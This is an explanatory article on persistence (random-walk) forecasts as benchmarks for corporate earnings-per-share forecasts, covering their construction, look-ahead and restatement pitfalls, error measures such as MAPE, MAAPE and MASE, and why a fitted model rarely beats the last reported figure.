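# The persistence (random-walk) forecast as a benchmark for corporate earnings forecasts

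## What is a persistence forecast of earnings, and how is one built?

A persistence forecast of corporate earnings uses a figure that a company has already reported, unchanged, as the forecast of a future figure. If a company earned $2.79 a share last year, its persistence forecast for this year is $2.79. Forecasters in other fields call the same rule the "naive forecast" or "no-change forecast". Accounting researchers usually call it the random-walk forecast, after the statistical process for which no better forecast exists. It is mainly used as a benchmark. Anyone who sells, publishes or relies on a more elaborate earnings forecast should be able to show that it is more accurate than a rule that takes a few seconds to apply.

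Forecasters usually predict earnings per share (EPS), a company's profit for a period divided by its number of shares. A share price equals EPS multiplied by the price-to-earnings ratio, and *Beating the Machine* (Kuryłek, 2026), a study of Polish companies, uses this identity to explain why investors want EPS forecasts.

### Quarters, announcements and two kinds of profit

Companies measure profit over fiscal years and quarters, which need not follow the calendar. Most US companies close their year on 31 December, but retailers often close theirs in January. Apple's year ends on the last Saturday of September and therefore runs for 52 or 53 weeks, according to *Post-earnings announcement drift*, a textbook chapter on quarterly earnings data. Compustat, a database of company accounts that many accounting researchers use, labels a year that ends in January 2021 as 2020.

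A quarter's EPS becomes public weeks after the quarter ends. One company in the chapter's data announced its EPS for the quarter to 31 December 2013 on 11 February 2014, 42 days later, and took 30 and 42 days to announce the next two quarters. US companies often publish the figure first in an earnings release. The full quarterly report, Form 10-Q, is due 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends, depending on the company's filing status, according to *SEC Releases Proposed Semiannual Reporting Rule*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick. The fourth quarter has no 10-Q because the annual report covers it. A forecaster who works only from these filings has to subtract EPS for the first three quarters from full-year EPS to get the fourth-quarter figure, which can be slightly off if the number of shares changed during the year.

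US companies have reported quarterly since 1970 (Cohen, Downes and colleagues, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, 2026), but in May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, proposed letting them file one report on their first six months instead of quarterly 10-Qs (SEC, *Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). It was still a proposal on 24 November, when a group of professors criticised it in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). Companies that chose the option could still publish first- and third-quarter results in earnings releases (Deloitte, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*). If a company stopped publishing those results, a forecaster would have only half-year earnings to carry forward.

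Profit also has two definitions. GAAP earnings follow US generally accepted accounting principles. Street earnings, which analysts usually forecast, exclude items that managers and analysts judge to be one-off. No set of rules governs these adjustments, and auditors do not check them. Moberg, Bradshaw and Sloan (2000), in *GAAP versus The Street*, gave "non-recurring" and "non-cash" charges as examples of what street figures leave out. In a later version of that paper, Bradshaw and Sloan (2002) found that differences between the two figures had become far more frequent and far larger over the previous 20 years.

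The analyst consensus is the mean or median of analysts' current forecasts for a company and period on a given date. Commercial services such as I/B/E/S collect these forecasts and record the company's actual earnings, using the analysts' definition of earnings. Many companies have few analysts or none. *A re-examination of analysts' superiority over time-series forecasts of annual earnings* (Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues, 2010) found a median of five analysts per company in US data from 1983 to 2008. Even in the later years of that period, about a quarter of US public companies had no one-year-ahead forecast in I/B/E/S. In Poland, by Kuryłek's figures, analysts cover about one listed company in five.

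A reported EPS of $0.49 is good or bad news only in comparison with what investors expected. The difference, actual minus expected, is the earnings surprise. Researchers have needed a measure of expected earnings since Ball and Brown's 1968 study, which set off decades of work on how share prices respond to earnings. People who value companies or estimate the return that shareholders require also need expected earnings, often for several years ahead. Before analysts' forecasts were widely available in machine-readable form, researchers had to derive these expectations from the company's own past earnings, and they still do for companies that no analyst follows.

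### The random walk

A random walk is a process whose next value is its present value plus an unpredictable change:

x(t+1) = x(t) + e(t+1)

Here x(t) is the value in period t and e(t+1) is the change from period t to period t+1. The change is zero on average, and nothing known in period t helps predict it. The best forecast of x(t+1) is therefore x(t).

The same argument holds for any number of periods. Two periods ahead, the value is x(t) + e(t+1) + e(t+2), and since both changes are zero on average, the best forecast is again x(t). *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025), which uses the rule as a baseline for predicting brain recordings, gives the general case, in which the forecast for h periods ahead is still the last value. If the changes are independent and each has variance s², the variance of the error is h times s², so the typical error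 grows with the square root of h. For example, if one year's change in a company's EPS has a standard deviation of $0.30, the error of the forecast for four years ahead has a standard deviation of $0.60, even though the forecast is the same number as next year's. A forecaster can estimate s² by averaging the squares of the past changes.

Some series rise or fall by a steady amount on top of the unpredictable part. A random walk with drift adds a constant average change per period, d:

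x(t+1) = x(t) + d + e(t+1)

With a drift of d per period, the forecast becomes x(t) + d for one period ahead and x(t) + hd for h periods ahead. (This is different from "post-earnings announcement drift", the tendency of share prices to keep moving in the direction of an earnings surprise for weeks after the announcement.) Drift matters because earnings tend to grow. Bradshaw and colleagues found that this growth typically made persistence forecasts of annual EPS without drift too low.

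The persistence forecast can be used for any series with past values, even one that does not follow a random walk. Whether it is the best forecast depends on how the series behaves, and annual and quarterly earnings behave differently. The classic finding that earnings look much like a random walk concerns annual figures. A toy shop's quarterly profit does not follow a random walk, because its fall after the Christmas quarter is predictable.

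Forecasts are compared with this crude rule because a forecast error can't be judged on its own. Missing by five cents a share would be a fine result for a company that swings between profit and loss, but a poor one for a water utility whose EPS moves by a cent or two. The persistence forecast measures how hard the series was to predict. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of forecasting methods, gives two everyday examples of weather and stock-market forecasters being judged this way. Weather forecasters are judged by how much they improve on predicting that tomorrow will be like today, and stock-market forecasters by how much they improve on today's price, a test most professionals fail.

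Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, show how easily a forecaster can be fooled without this comparison. They fitted several models to a series that behaves like a random walk. On a chart, the forecasts followed the actual values closely, but the models did little more than repeat the previous value. The chart misleads because viewers notice the small horizontal gap between the lines, while the forecast error is the vertical gap. On a true random walk, any apparent gain over persistence is luck and should disappear in a large enough sample. For series with a clear seasonal pattern, they call for a seasonal benchmark, and they criticize papers at leading machine-learning conferences that use a non-seasonal one. This matters a good deal for quarterly earnings, as the retailer example below will show.

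### Building the forecast step by step

The first step in building a persistence forecast is to set the forecast date, which determines what counts as known. For a live forecast, the date is today. In a historical test, the researcher picks a past date and has to ignore everything announced after it. A test against analysts also has to pair each persistence forecast with an analyst consensus from a specific date. Bradshaw and colleagues, for instance, paired the consensus in each of the 36 months before a company's announcement with a persistence forecast.

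The next step is to find the latest earnings figure that was public on that date. A figure becomes public when the company announces it, which may be six weeks after the quarter ends. *Post-earnings announcement drift* describes cases in which a company seems to have delayed one quarter's results and then announced two quarters on the same day. Until that day, the latest public figure is the last one announced before the delay.

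The next step is to choose the definition of earnings that will be used to score the forecast, and to take the past figure from the same series. If the actual value will be street EPS from I/B/E/S, the value carried forward should be too. Bradshaw and colleagues did this for both the analysts' forecasts and the persistence forecast, so that the errors would be comparable. Both figures should come from the same database, even if both are "street" earnings, because databases disagree. *Differences in Commercial Database Reported Earnings* compares the earnings recorded by I/B/E/S, Zacks and First Call with those in Compustat, and finds differences large enough to drive the conclusions of published research.

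In a two-for-one share split, each share becomes two, so the same profit produces half the EPS. A company that earned $0.44 a share before the split earned $0.22 on the new share count, so the forecaster carries forward $0.22. If the split falls between the forecast and the announcement, the forecaster halves the forecast too. This puts the forecast and the actual figure in the same unit without changing the company's expected profit, so it does not let later news into the forecast. Kuryłek avoided the problem by excluding every company with a split or reverse split, and ended with 267 companies. This method is simple, but it drops companies because of something that happened during the test.

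The value carried forward can be the quarter just reported, the same quarter a year earlier or, for annual forecasts, the last full year. When using the same quarter a year earlier, matching by calendar months rather than fiscal quarter number avoids errors if a company changes its fiscal year. One company in the textbook chapter's data moved its year-end from December to September in 2014, so January to March changed from its first quarter to its second. Matching second quarter with second quarter would have carried forward April to June of the year before, which is the wrong season. A subtler problem is the extra week that Apple adds every five or six years to keep its quarters in line with the calendar. Its first quarter of fiscal 2017 had 14 weeks instead of 13, which gave it nearly 8% more selling time than the first quarter of the year before or after.

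A persistence forecast carries a loss forward just as it does a profit, although losses tend not to last as long as profits. Bradshaw and colleagues excluded forecasts that started from a loss, then added them back as a check and found that their overall conclusions held.

The last step is to record the forecast, its date and the source of the earnings figure, and then to leave the forecast unchanged except to adjust for stock splits. An analyst who forecasts two months later may have seen a profit warning, a competitor's results or another quarter of the company's own results. Researchers call the benefit of this later news a timing advantage, and a dated, unchanged forecast at least makes it visible.

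### The three versions and their formulas

Let Q(t) be the EPS for quarter t, the latest quarter the company has reported, and let F(t+1) be the EPS forecast for the next quarter.

Last-quarter persistence carries forward the quarter just reported:

F(t+1) = Q(t)

Same-quarter persistence carries forward the same fiscal quarter of the year before. Researchers also call it the seasonal random walk:

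F(t+1) = Q(t−3)

Quarter t−3 is four quarters before quarter t+1. Many researchers count back from the quarter they are forecasting, so they write the same rule with a lag of four. *Time-Series Models Forecasting Performance in the Baltic Stock Market* (Grigaliūnienė, 2013) uses this notation.

Same-quarter persistence with drift adds the average change from one year to the next:

F(t+1) = Q(t−3) + d

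Here d is the average year-over-year change, Q(s) − Q(s−4), over the past quarters s for which the forecaster has both figures. Last-quarter persistence can also include a drift, which is the average change from one quarter to the next. These four forecasts, same-quarter and last-quarter persistence with and without drift, are the first four of the six models in Foster's 1977 study of quarterly accounting data, and later researchers have continued to use them as benchmarks.

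Annual persistence has two forms. With A(Y) for the EPS of the last full year Y, the first is:

F(Y+1) = A(Y)

The second adds up the last four reported quarters:

F(Y+1) = Q(t) + Q(t−1) + Q(t−2) + Q(t−3)

Just after a company announces its full-year results, the two forms give the same number because they add up the same four quarters. They differ once the company reports the first quarter of the new year, when the second form replaces the oldest quarter with the newest. Bradshaw and colleagues used the first form for their main results and the second as a check. For earnings two or three years ahead, they carried forward the same last full-year figure with no growth.

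The quarterly versions differ at longer horizons (the horizon is the time between the forecast and the announcement of the figure). Last-quarter persistence forecasts the same number for every future quarter, while same-quarter persistence repeats the latest four quarterly figures each year. If a company's earnings followed a seasonal random walk, forecasts for one to four quarters ahead would all be equally uncertain, because each is one yearly change away from a known figure.

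The versions without drift have no parameters to estimate, so they can be used for companies with short histories. Last-quarter persistence needs one reported quarter, and same-quarter persistence needs four. Adding drift takes at least five quarters, and in practice many more, because an average of one or two changes is mostly noise. The textbook chapter uses 20 quarters. More elaborate models need even longer records, which can exclude many companies. In the data of Bradshaw and colleagues, requiring ten years of past earnings would have removed more than 60% of the observations and left the older, more stable companies. In their 1989 study of share prices after earnings announcements, Bernard and Thomas used a more elaborate model for companies with at least 16 quarters of history and plain same-quarter persistence for the rest.

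### A worked example

The following retailer is invented. Its fourth quarter contains the holiday season, and its EPS, in dollars, is as follows.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 2.55 |
| Year two | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 2.79 |
| Change | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The company has just announced earnings for the fourth quarter of year two, and the task is to forecast earnings for the first quarter of year three. The drift is the average of the four yearly changes, 0.06. The company later reports earnings of 0.49 for that quarter.

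| Version | Calculation | Forecast | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-quarter persistence | fourth quarter of year two | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Same-quarter persistence | first quarter of year two | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Same-quarter persistence with drift | 0.44 + 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

All three are persistence forecasts of the same figure from the same data, yet the largest error is 81 times the smallest. A rival forecast of 0.60 would miss by 0.11, which is much better than last-quarter persistence but worse than the other two. A report that it "beat the random walk" would therefore mean little unless it specified which version was used.

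Last-quarter persistence misses by 0.76, 0.11, 0.05 and 0.80 in the four quarters of year two. Nearly all of that error comes in the first and fourth quarters, as earnings fall from the holiday peak and rise to it again. Same-quarter persistence misses by 0.04, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10 in the same quarters, so the two versions tie in the third. The ranking could easily reverse for a company whose sales are not seasonal, since its latest quarter reflects the most recent news about the business and has no holiday peak to distort it.

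Adding drift does not correct a badly chosen starting point. The retailer's EPS rose by 0.90 over the seven steps from the first quarter of year one to the fourth quarter of year two, or about 0.13 a quarter. Last-quarter persistence with that drift forecasts 1.43, which is even further from the actual 0.49 than the 1.30 forecast without drift. In this example, the method of averaging the drift matters less than the starting point. Grigaliūnienė calculates the drift "over the quarter of interest". If that means using only past first quarters, the retailer's drift is 0.04 and the forecast is 0.48, which also misses by 0.01 but is too low instead of too high.

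The annual persistence forecast for year three is 2.79, whether it uses the last full-year figure or the sum of the last four quarters. Once the company has reported 0.49 for the first quarter, the four-quarter sum rises to 2.84, while the full-year figure stays at 2.79. The holiday peak doesn't distort either forecast, because each total includes exactly one holiday quarter.

### How the construction goes wrong

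The easiest mistake is to use a quarter that the company had not yet announced. Suppose the retailer's fiscal year ends on 31 January, it announces fourth-quarter earnings on 10 March, and the forecast date is 15 February. A database sorted by quarter-end date shows 1.30 next to 31 January, so a program that selects by that date will use 1.30, even though the latest public figure on 15 February was the third quarter's 0.50. This error is called look-ahead bias, which means using information from after the forecast date in a historical test. Hewamalage and colleagues give a simple example from outside finance, in which a model is supposed to forecast one day ahead but uses statistics for the whole of the current day, so nobody could run it before midnight.

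Look-ahead bias usually makes a forecast look more accurate, since newer figures tend to be better predictors, but it makes this retailer's last-quarter forecast look worse. The correct forecast on 15 February was 0.50, which missed by only 0.01, while the leaked figure of 1.30 missed by 0.81. A rival forecast tested against the leaked figure would look much better than it should. Same-quarter persistence is safer, because the figure it carries forward has usually been public for most of a year. Adding drift can reintroduce the bias if the average includes a change not yet known, such as the fourth quarter's change of 0.10. The three changes known on 15 February average just under 0.05, which gives a forecast of about 0.49.

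A restated figure is harder to spot. Companies sometimes revise past earnings, for example after selling a division, and some databases overwrite the original number. Suppose the retailer first reported 0.44 for the first quarter of year two, then restated it to 0.47 when it announced its results a year later. A researcher who downloads the data afterwards builds a same-quarter forecast from 0.47 and records an error of 0.02. A forecaster at the time would have used 0.44 and missed by 0.05, so the restatement makes the baseline look more accurate than it could have been. If the company published the restatement before the forecast date, using the revised figure does no harm, and it may well be the better choice.

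It is less clear how much restatements matter in practice. Compustat restates past earnings, and Livnat and Mendenhall (2006), in *Comparing the Post-Earnings Announcement Drift*, examined whether this helped explain why share prices drift further after surprises measured against analysts' forecasts than after surprises measured against a time-series model. They found that it contributed little. This is somewhat reassuring for studies of share prices across thousands of companies, but it doesn't show how far a restated figure can shift the error for a single company. Using the figures as first reported removes that uncertainty.

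The third mistake is to score a street forecast against a GAAP figure. Suppose that in the first quarter of year three the retailer closes a warehouse at a cost of 0.15 a share. It reports street EPS of 0.49 and GAAP EPS of 0.34. Analysts had forecast street EPS of 0.48, and same-quarter persistence, also based on street figures, gave 0.44. Scored against street EPS, the analysts miss by 0.01 and persistence by 0.05. Scored against GAAP EPS, the analysts miss by 0.14 and persistence by 0.10, so persistence appears more accurate. A mismatch can also make persistence look worse. If last year's GAAP figure included a large one-off charge, using that figure to forecast street earnings carries over a charge that the actual street figure will exclude.

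Accounting researchers long compared GAAP results with forecasts of street earnings, because they had GAAP results for most companies but few GAAP forecasts. When GAAP forecasts became available, Bradshaw, Christensen and colleagues (2018), in *Analysts' GAAP earnings forecasts and their implications for accounting research*, found that the GAAP forecast errors produced by the older method contained 37% measurement error. The mismatch had already cast doubt on a well-known finding by Bradshaw and Sloan, that share prices were responding more and more strongly to street earnings than to GAAP earnings. *Another Look at GAAP versus The Street* (2006) examined whether the mismatch was producing that gap. The 2018 study corrected for the mismatch and still found that investors preferred street earnings. But an error of that size is much more likely to change the result when comparing two forecasts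 that differ by a few cents a share.

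## How are the errors scored, and can the score change the winner?

When two forecasts cover one company and one quarter, the closer one wins on any sensible measure. But a test usually covers hundreds or thousands of companies, so the researcher has to combine the errors into one number. Each way of combining them gives some errors more weight than others, and a different weighting can change which forecast wins.

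### Errors in dollars

Let a be the actual EPS, f the forecast and n the number of forecasts. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, whatever its direction:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |a − f|

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared misses. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is in dollars again:

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (a − f)²]

One miss of $1.00 counts as much as ten misses of $0.10 in the MAE, but as much as a hundred in the MSE. The MSE therefore favors a forecaster who avoids huge misses, even one who is slightly off in ordinary quarters.

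The best forecast for a company also depends on which of the two measures is used. Suppose that a company's next EPS is equally likely to be 0.46, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 or, if a large contract fails, −0.96. The median is 0.48 and the mean is 0.20. Forecasting the median gives an expected absolute error of 0.30, against 0.46 for the mean. But forecasting the mean gives the lower RMSE, 0.58 against 0.64, even though none of the five possible outcomes is close to 0.20.

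For any set of outcomes, the median minimizes the total absolute error and the mean minimizes the total squared error. Raising the forecast by a cent adds a cent of absolute error for every outcome below it and removes a cent for every outcome above it, so the total stops falling at the median, where half the outcomes lie on each side. If a is the outcome and f is the forecast, the slope of the total squared error with respect to f is −2Σ(a − f). The slope is zero at the mean, where the positive and negative errors cancel.

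Gu and Wu (2003), in *Earnings skewness and analyst forecast bias*, attribute part of the apparent bias in analysts' forecasts to skewed earnings. If earnings are skewed and analysts try to minimize absolute error, they should forecast the median, which will look biased to a researcher who compares it with mean earnings. *Loss Function Assumptions in Rational Expectations Tests on Financial Analysts' Earnings Forecasts* similarly found that the choice of loss function affects whether analysts appear to use public information efficiently. Tests based on squared error suggested that they neglected some of it, but tests based on absolute error found virtually no sign of this.

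The same mismatch can make a statistical model lose to a naive rule. In an infectious-disease example from *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018), a naive method beat a model's one-step-ahead forecasts on both absolute and percentage error. The model's forecasts were optimal only for squared error.

In practice, a forecaster has to estimate the mean or median from limited data, and a few extreme values can shift an estimated mean a long way. *Tail-Heaviness, Asymmetry, and Profitability Forecasting by Quantile Regression* (Tian, Yim and Newton, 2021) compared forecasts of company profitability from ordinary regression, which estimates the mean, with forecasts from median regression. Median regression had lower absolute error. Its advantage grew as extreme profits and losses became more common, and in those conditions it could have lower squared error too.

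### Why percentage errors suit EPS badly

Errors in dollars per share depend on how many shares a company has. A company that earns $20 a share will usually miss by more dollars than one that earns $0.20, and a few such companies can decide the result. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, cite a re-examination of a forecasting competition in which five of the 1,001 data series dominated the RMSE rankings.

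The usual remedy is to divide each miss by the actual value, |a − f| / |a|, and average the results to get the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). This works for sales or electricity demand, which stay well above zero, but EPS can be close to zero, zero or negative. A miss of five cents is a 5% error if the company earned $1.00 a share and a 500% error if it earned $0.01. If the company broke even, the percentage is undefined.

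Percentage error behaves even more strangely when companies report losses. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) notes that it is only for strictly positive quantities. Earnings researchers work around this by dividing the error by the size of the loss. If two companies were each forecast to earn $0.10, and one lost $0.02 while the other lost $2.00, the errors would be 600% and 105%. The second forecast scores far better, even though it missed by $2.10 and the first missed by $0.12.

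Percentage error also favours low forecasts. When actual earnings are positive, a forecast between zero and the actual figure has an error of at most 100%, while the error of a forecast that is too high has no limit. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) shows that, for positive quantities, the forecast with the lowest expected percentage error is the median after each outcome's probability is divided by its value. If EPS is equally likely to be 0.10, 0.50 or 0.60, the relative weights are 10, 2 and 1.67, so the best forecast by this measure is 0.10, even though the company will probably earn at least five times that. This favours persistence in a comparison with analysts, because persistence forecasts of annual EPS tend to be too low, whereas the typical analyst forecast in the US data of Bradshaw and colleagues was too high.

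Hewamalage and colleagues warn that percentage measures can understate forecast errors at a seasonal company's earnings peaks and overstate them at its troughs. A five-cent miss is about 4% of the invented retailer's holiday-quarter EPS of 1.30, but 11% of its first-quarter EPS of 0.44.

These problems are common in real earnings data. Bradshaw and colleagues counted how many forecasts of annual EPS missed by more than 100% of the reported figure:

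| Months before the announcement | Analysts | Annual persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 16.5% | 19.5% |
| 23 | 28.8% | 23.9% |
| 35 | 31.9% | 25.6% |

Three years ahead, then, more than a quarter of all the forecasts were off by more than the whole of what the company earned.

### Caps, share prices and angles

Earlier researchers capped very large errors, a step that statisticians call winsorizing. Several of the best-known comparisons of analysts with statistical models set the cap at 100% and recorded every larger error as exactly 100%. The cap did little harm in Fried and Givoly's 1982 study of 424 companies, where only about 0.5% of errors exceeded 100%.

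The cap removes much of the information in the test when many errors exceed it. If a company earns $0.01, forecasts of $0.03 and $0.90 both score 100% and tie. The cap also removes the extra penalty for wild overestimates, which then score no worse than a forecast of zero. At 35 months, it would have lowered almost 32% of the analysts' errors but only 26% of the persistence errors, which probably favours the analysts. Deleting large errors is no safer, and if the researcher deletes one side's forecast but keeps the other's, the two averages no longer cover the same companies.

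Bradshaw and colleagues therefore divided each error by the share price on the date of the analysts' forecast:

price-scaled error = |a − f| / price

The share price used as the denominator is always positive and is known before the result, so a bad year cannot shrink it. Fewer than 1% of the errors exceeded 100% of the price at any horizon. Researchers often state these errors in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so an error of 100 basis points on a $20 share is 20 cents.

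Scaling errors by share price gives more weight to companies with low price-to-earnings ratios, so it favours forecasters who do well on those companies. A 10% miss on earnings is 1% of the price for a company that trades at ten times earnings, but only 0.2% for one that trades at fifty times. This weighting makes sense for an investor who cares about errors relative to the money at stake, but it is less useful for judging how well a method predicts profits.

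The divisor can change which version of persistence is more accurate. A 1977 study by Albrecht and colleagues, which Bradshaw and colleagues describe, compared annual persistence with and without drift. The version without drift was more accurate when the researchers divided earnings by shareholders' equity, and less accurate when they did not.

Another approach keeps the percentage error but limits its effect. Kim and Kim (2016), in *A new metric of absolute percentage error for intermittent demand forecasts*, proposed the mean arctangent absolute percentage error (MAAPE):

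MAAPE = (1/n) Σ arctan(|a − f| / |a|)

In a right triangle with one short side equal to the actual value and the other equal to the miss, the percentage error is the slope of the long side, and its arctangent is that side's angle. As the percentage error grows, the angle approaches a right angle, about 1.571 radians, but never reaches it. A 10% error scores 0.100, a 100% error 0.785, a 1,000% error 1.471 and a 2,000% error only slightly more, at 1.521.

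Kuryłek used MAAPE because some of the Polish companies earned close to nothing, and set the score at zero when both the forecast and the actual figure are zero. The measure favors forecasts with many small percentage errors, and making a large error even larger raises the score only slightly. Because MAAPE is still based on percentage errors, nearly every forecast for a company that earns almost nothing will score close to the maximum.

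### A data set with two winners

The following four companies are invented. A model competes with persistence, and all figures are in dollars.

| Company | Share price | Actual EPS | Persistence | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| C | 20 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| D | 80 | 4.00 | 2.80 | 3.60 |

| Measure | Persistence | Model | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
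| MAE | $0.42 | $0.16 | Model |
| RMSE | $0.62 | $0.21 | Model |
| MAPE | 35% | 107.5% | Persistence |
| MAPE, errors capped at 100% | 35% | 32.5% | Model |
| MAAPE | 0.33 | 0.41 | Persistence |
| Price-scaled error | 1.15% | 0.58% | Model |

The model is closer than persistence for three of the four companies, yet its MAPE is three times as high. Company A, where the model missed by eight cents, accounts for 400 of the 430 percentage points in the model's total percentage error. Without that company, the model would win on every measure. Company D similarly contributes 93% of persistence's squared error, but the model would still have the lower RMSE without it.

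The four-company example is an extreme case, and rankings by different error measures usually differ less in a larger sample. Armstrong and Collopy ranked 11 forecasting methods on 18 annual series, using six error measures. The ranking by RMSE had a correlation of −0.31 with the ranking by median error relative to the random walk, so methods that ranked higher on one tended to rank lower on the other. With 90 series, the correlation was 0.79.

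Even in a large sample, the winner can depend on the measure, because each measure weights errors differently. In Kuryłek's test on 267 companies, same-quarter persistence had the lowest MAAPE, while Google's language model Gemini had the lowest MAE and RMSE. It is safest to choose the measure before seeing the results, based on what the forecast is for, and to publish the results on the other measures too.

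### Scores relative to persistence

None of these measures accounts for how hard the earnings were to predict. Theil's U2 does so by dividing the forecaster's RMSE by the random walk's, so a value below one means the forecaster did better. Armstrong and Collopy proposed a simpler ratio for single forecasts, the relative absolute error, which divides one miss by the random walk's miss on the same figure. For the retailer, the rival forecast of 0.60 missed by 0.11 and same-quarter persistence missed by 0.05, which gives a ratio of 2.2.

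This ratio becomes very large when persistence is almost exactly right and infinite when it has no error, which can easily happen with figures in whole cents. Armstrong and Collopy replaced ratios below 0.01 or above 10 with those limits. They also counted how often a method beat the random walk. This count ranked the methods more consistently from sample to sample than any other measure they tested, but it doesn't measure the size of the gains and losses.

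Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing by an average of many past persistence errors instead. Their mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is:

MASE = MAE of the forecast / average of |Q(s) − Q(s−1)| over past quarters s

For seasonal data, the researcher can replace Q(s−1) with Q(s−4). The retailer's EPS changed by an average of 0.37 from one quarter to the next, but by only 0.06 from the same quarter a year earlier. The rival's miss of 0.11 therefore gives a MASE of about 0.3 on the first scale and about 1.8 on the second, so the same forecast can look excellent or poor depending on the scale.

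A MASE below one does not prove a win over persistence, nor does one above one prove a loss, because the denominator is persistence's error in an earlier period. If earnings have since become more volatile, persistence might score 1.5, and a forecaster with 1.2 would beat it. A direct comparison needs both forecasts' errors from the test period. *IND-Eval* (Haugland, Gulin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of industrial data, divides each model's error by that of the seasonal naive forecast, so a value below one means the model beat that forecast.

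The result can depend on how such ratios are averaged. If a model's error is half that of persistence for one company and double for another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which makes the model look worse than persistence. Their geometric mean, the square root of 0.5 × 2, is 1, which indicates a tie. Armstrong and Collopy, and Haugland and colleagues, use geometric means.

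The skill score turns the ratio into an improvement:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's error / baseline's error)

A skill score of 0.25 means the forecaster's error is a quarter smaller than the baseline's. Zero means no improvement, and a negative score means the baseline was better. The score has little meaning unless the error measure is named. In the four-company example, the model's score against persistence is 0.88 on MSE, 0.66 on RMSE, 0.62 on MAE and −2.07 on MAPE.

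The same improvement looks larger in MSE than in RMSE, because RMSE is the square root of MSE. If a forecaster cuts the MSE by 30%, 70% of it remains, and √0.70 is 0.837, so the RMSE falls by only 16%. For small improvements, the percentage cut in RMSE is about half the cut in MSE. Readers need this conversion to interpret the skill scores that Elend and colleagues published for neural networks in 2020, because a 30% cut in MSE, described as "30% more accurate", could be misread as misses that are 30% smaller.

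### Will earnings rise or fall?

Some tests score only whether a forecast gets the direction of earnings right. Persistence predicts neither a rise nor a fall, because it forecasts no change from the figure it carries forward. Counting "no change" as wrong would give it a score near zero and make any rival look very good by comparison, so such a test needs a different naive rule.

A coin toss, which is right half the time, is too easy to beat because earnings rise more often than they fall. Bradshaw and colleagues studied companies that had made a profit in the starting year. Eleven months before the announcement, the median persistence error (forecast minus actual) was −0.52% of the share price, so more than half of the companies earned more than the year before. The upper quartile of the errors was positive, so at least a quarter earned less. Always predicting a rise would therefore have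 been right more than 50% but at most 75% of the time in that sample.

If 60% of the earnings figures in a test rise, a rule that always predicts a rise scores 60%. A model that scores 58% beats a coin flip but does worse than this rule. The researcher should score the rule on the same companies and years as the model, because the share of companies with rising earnings drops in a recession.

Quarterly tests also have to specify which earlier quarter the change is measured from. "Always rise" is a reasonable rule for changes from the same quarter a year earlier. For changes from the previous quarter, same-quarter persistence gives a direction. It forecasts that the retailer's EPS will fall from 1.30 to 0.44 after the holidays, so a model that predicts this fall has captured only the seasonal pattern. Persistence with drift also gives a direction, and for a company whose earnings have grown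 on average, it always forecasts a rise.

A forecaster can correctly predict whether earnings will rise or fall and still be less accurate than persistence. The rival forecast for the retailer correctly implied a rise from the previous year's 0.44, but its error was more than twice that of same-quarter persistence.

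## Why is the last reported figure hard to beat?

A forecast can beat persistence only by predicting part of the change from the last reported figure to the next one. For annual earnings, the predictable part is usually small. A forecaster also has to estimate it from a short record, and errors in that estimate can easily outweigh the potential gain in accuracy. The calculations below apply to annual earnings and to any other series without a seasonal pattern.

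### How much a perfect model could gain

Suppose that a company's earnings do not follow a random walk, but tend to return to a normal level:

x(t+1) = m + f(x(t) − m) + e(t+1)

Here m is the normal level, f is the fraction of the gap that remains after one year, and e is an unpredictable change with variance s². If f is 1, earnings follow a random walk. If a company normally earns $2.00 a share, earned $3.00 last year, and f is 0.9, the best forecast for this year is $2.90, and the persistence forecast is $3.00.

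Someone who knew m and f exactly would miss only by e, so their MSE would be s². Persistence misses by more:

x(t+1) − x(t) = e(t+1) − (1 − f)(x(t) − m)

The two parts of this error are unrelated, so the MSE is the sum of their average squares. To find the second one, let V be the variance of earnings around m. Since V is the same every year, V = f²V + s², which gives V = s²/(1 − f²). The MSE of persistence is therefore:

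s² + (1 − f)² × s²/(1 − f²) = 2s²/(1 + f)

The perfect model's MSE, s², is (1 + f)/2 times persistence's MSE, a reduction of (1 − f)/2. That is only 5% when f is 0.9 and 20% when f is 0.6. The RMSE falls by about half as much, 2.5% and 10.6%.

The same quantity, (1 − f)/2, is also the size of the negative correlation between one year's change in earnings and the next year's, so a forecaster can judge the potential gain from the data. Bradshaw and colleagues found that this correlation was very small for annual EPS, and cited this as one reason that adding parameters to a random walk helped little.

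### What it costs to estimate the model

In practice nobody knows m and f. A forecaster has to estimate them, usually by fitting a straight line that relates each year's earnings to the previous year's. With n observations, the height of the line in the middle of the data has an error variance of s²/n. The slope has an error variance of about (1 − f²)/n, which is multiplied by the squared distance from the middle, on average s²/(1 − f²), and so adds another s²/n. The fitted model's MSE is therefore about:

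s²(1 + 2/n)

Estimating the two coefficients of a first-order autoregression from 40 observations raises its mean squared error (MSE) by roughly 5%. If the slope f is 0.9, the model's MSE would be 95% of persistence's if the coefficients were known. Estimation error raises that to 0.95 × 1.05, or 99.75%, which removes nearly all of the gain. The model breaks even with persistence when the number of observations equals 2(1 + f)/(1 − f).

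| f | Perfect model's cut in MSE | Observations needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.5% | 78 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 38 |
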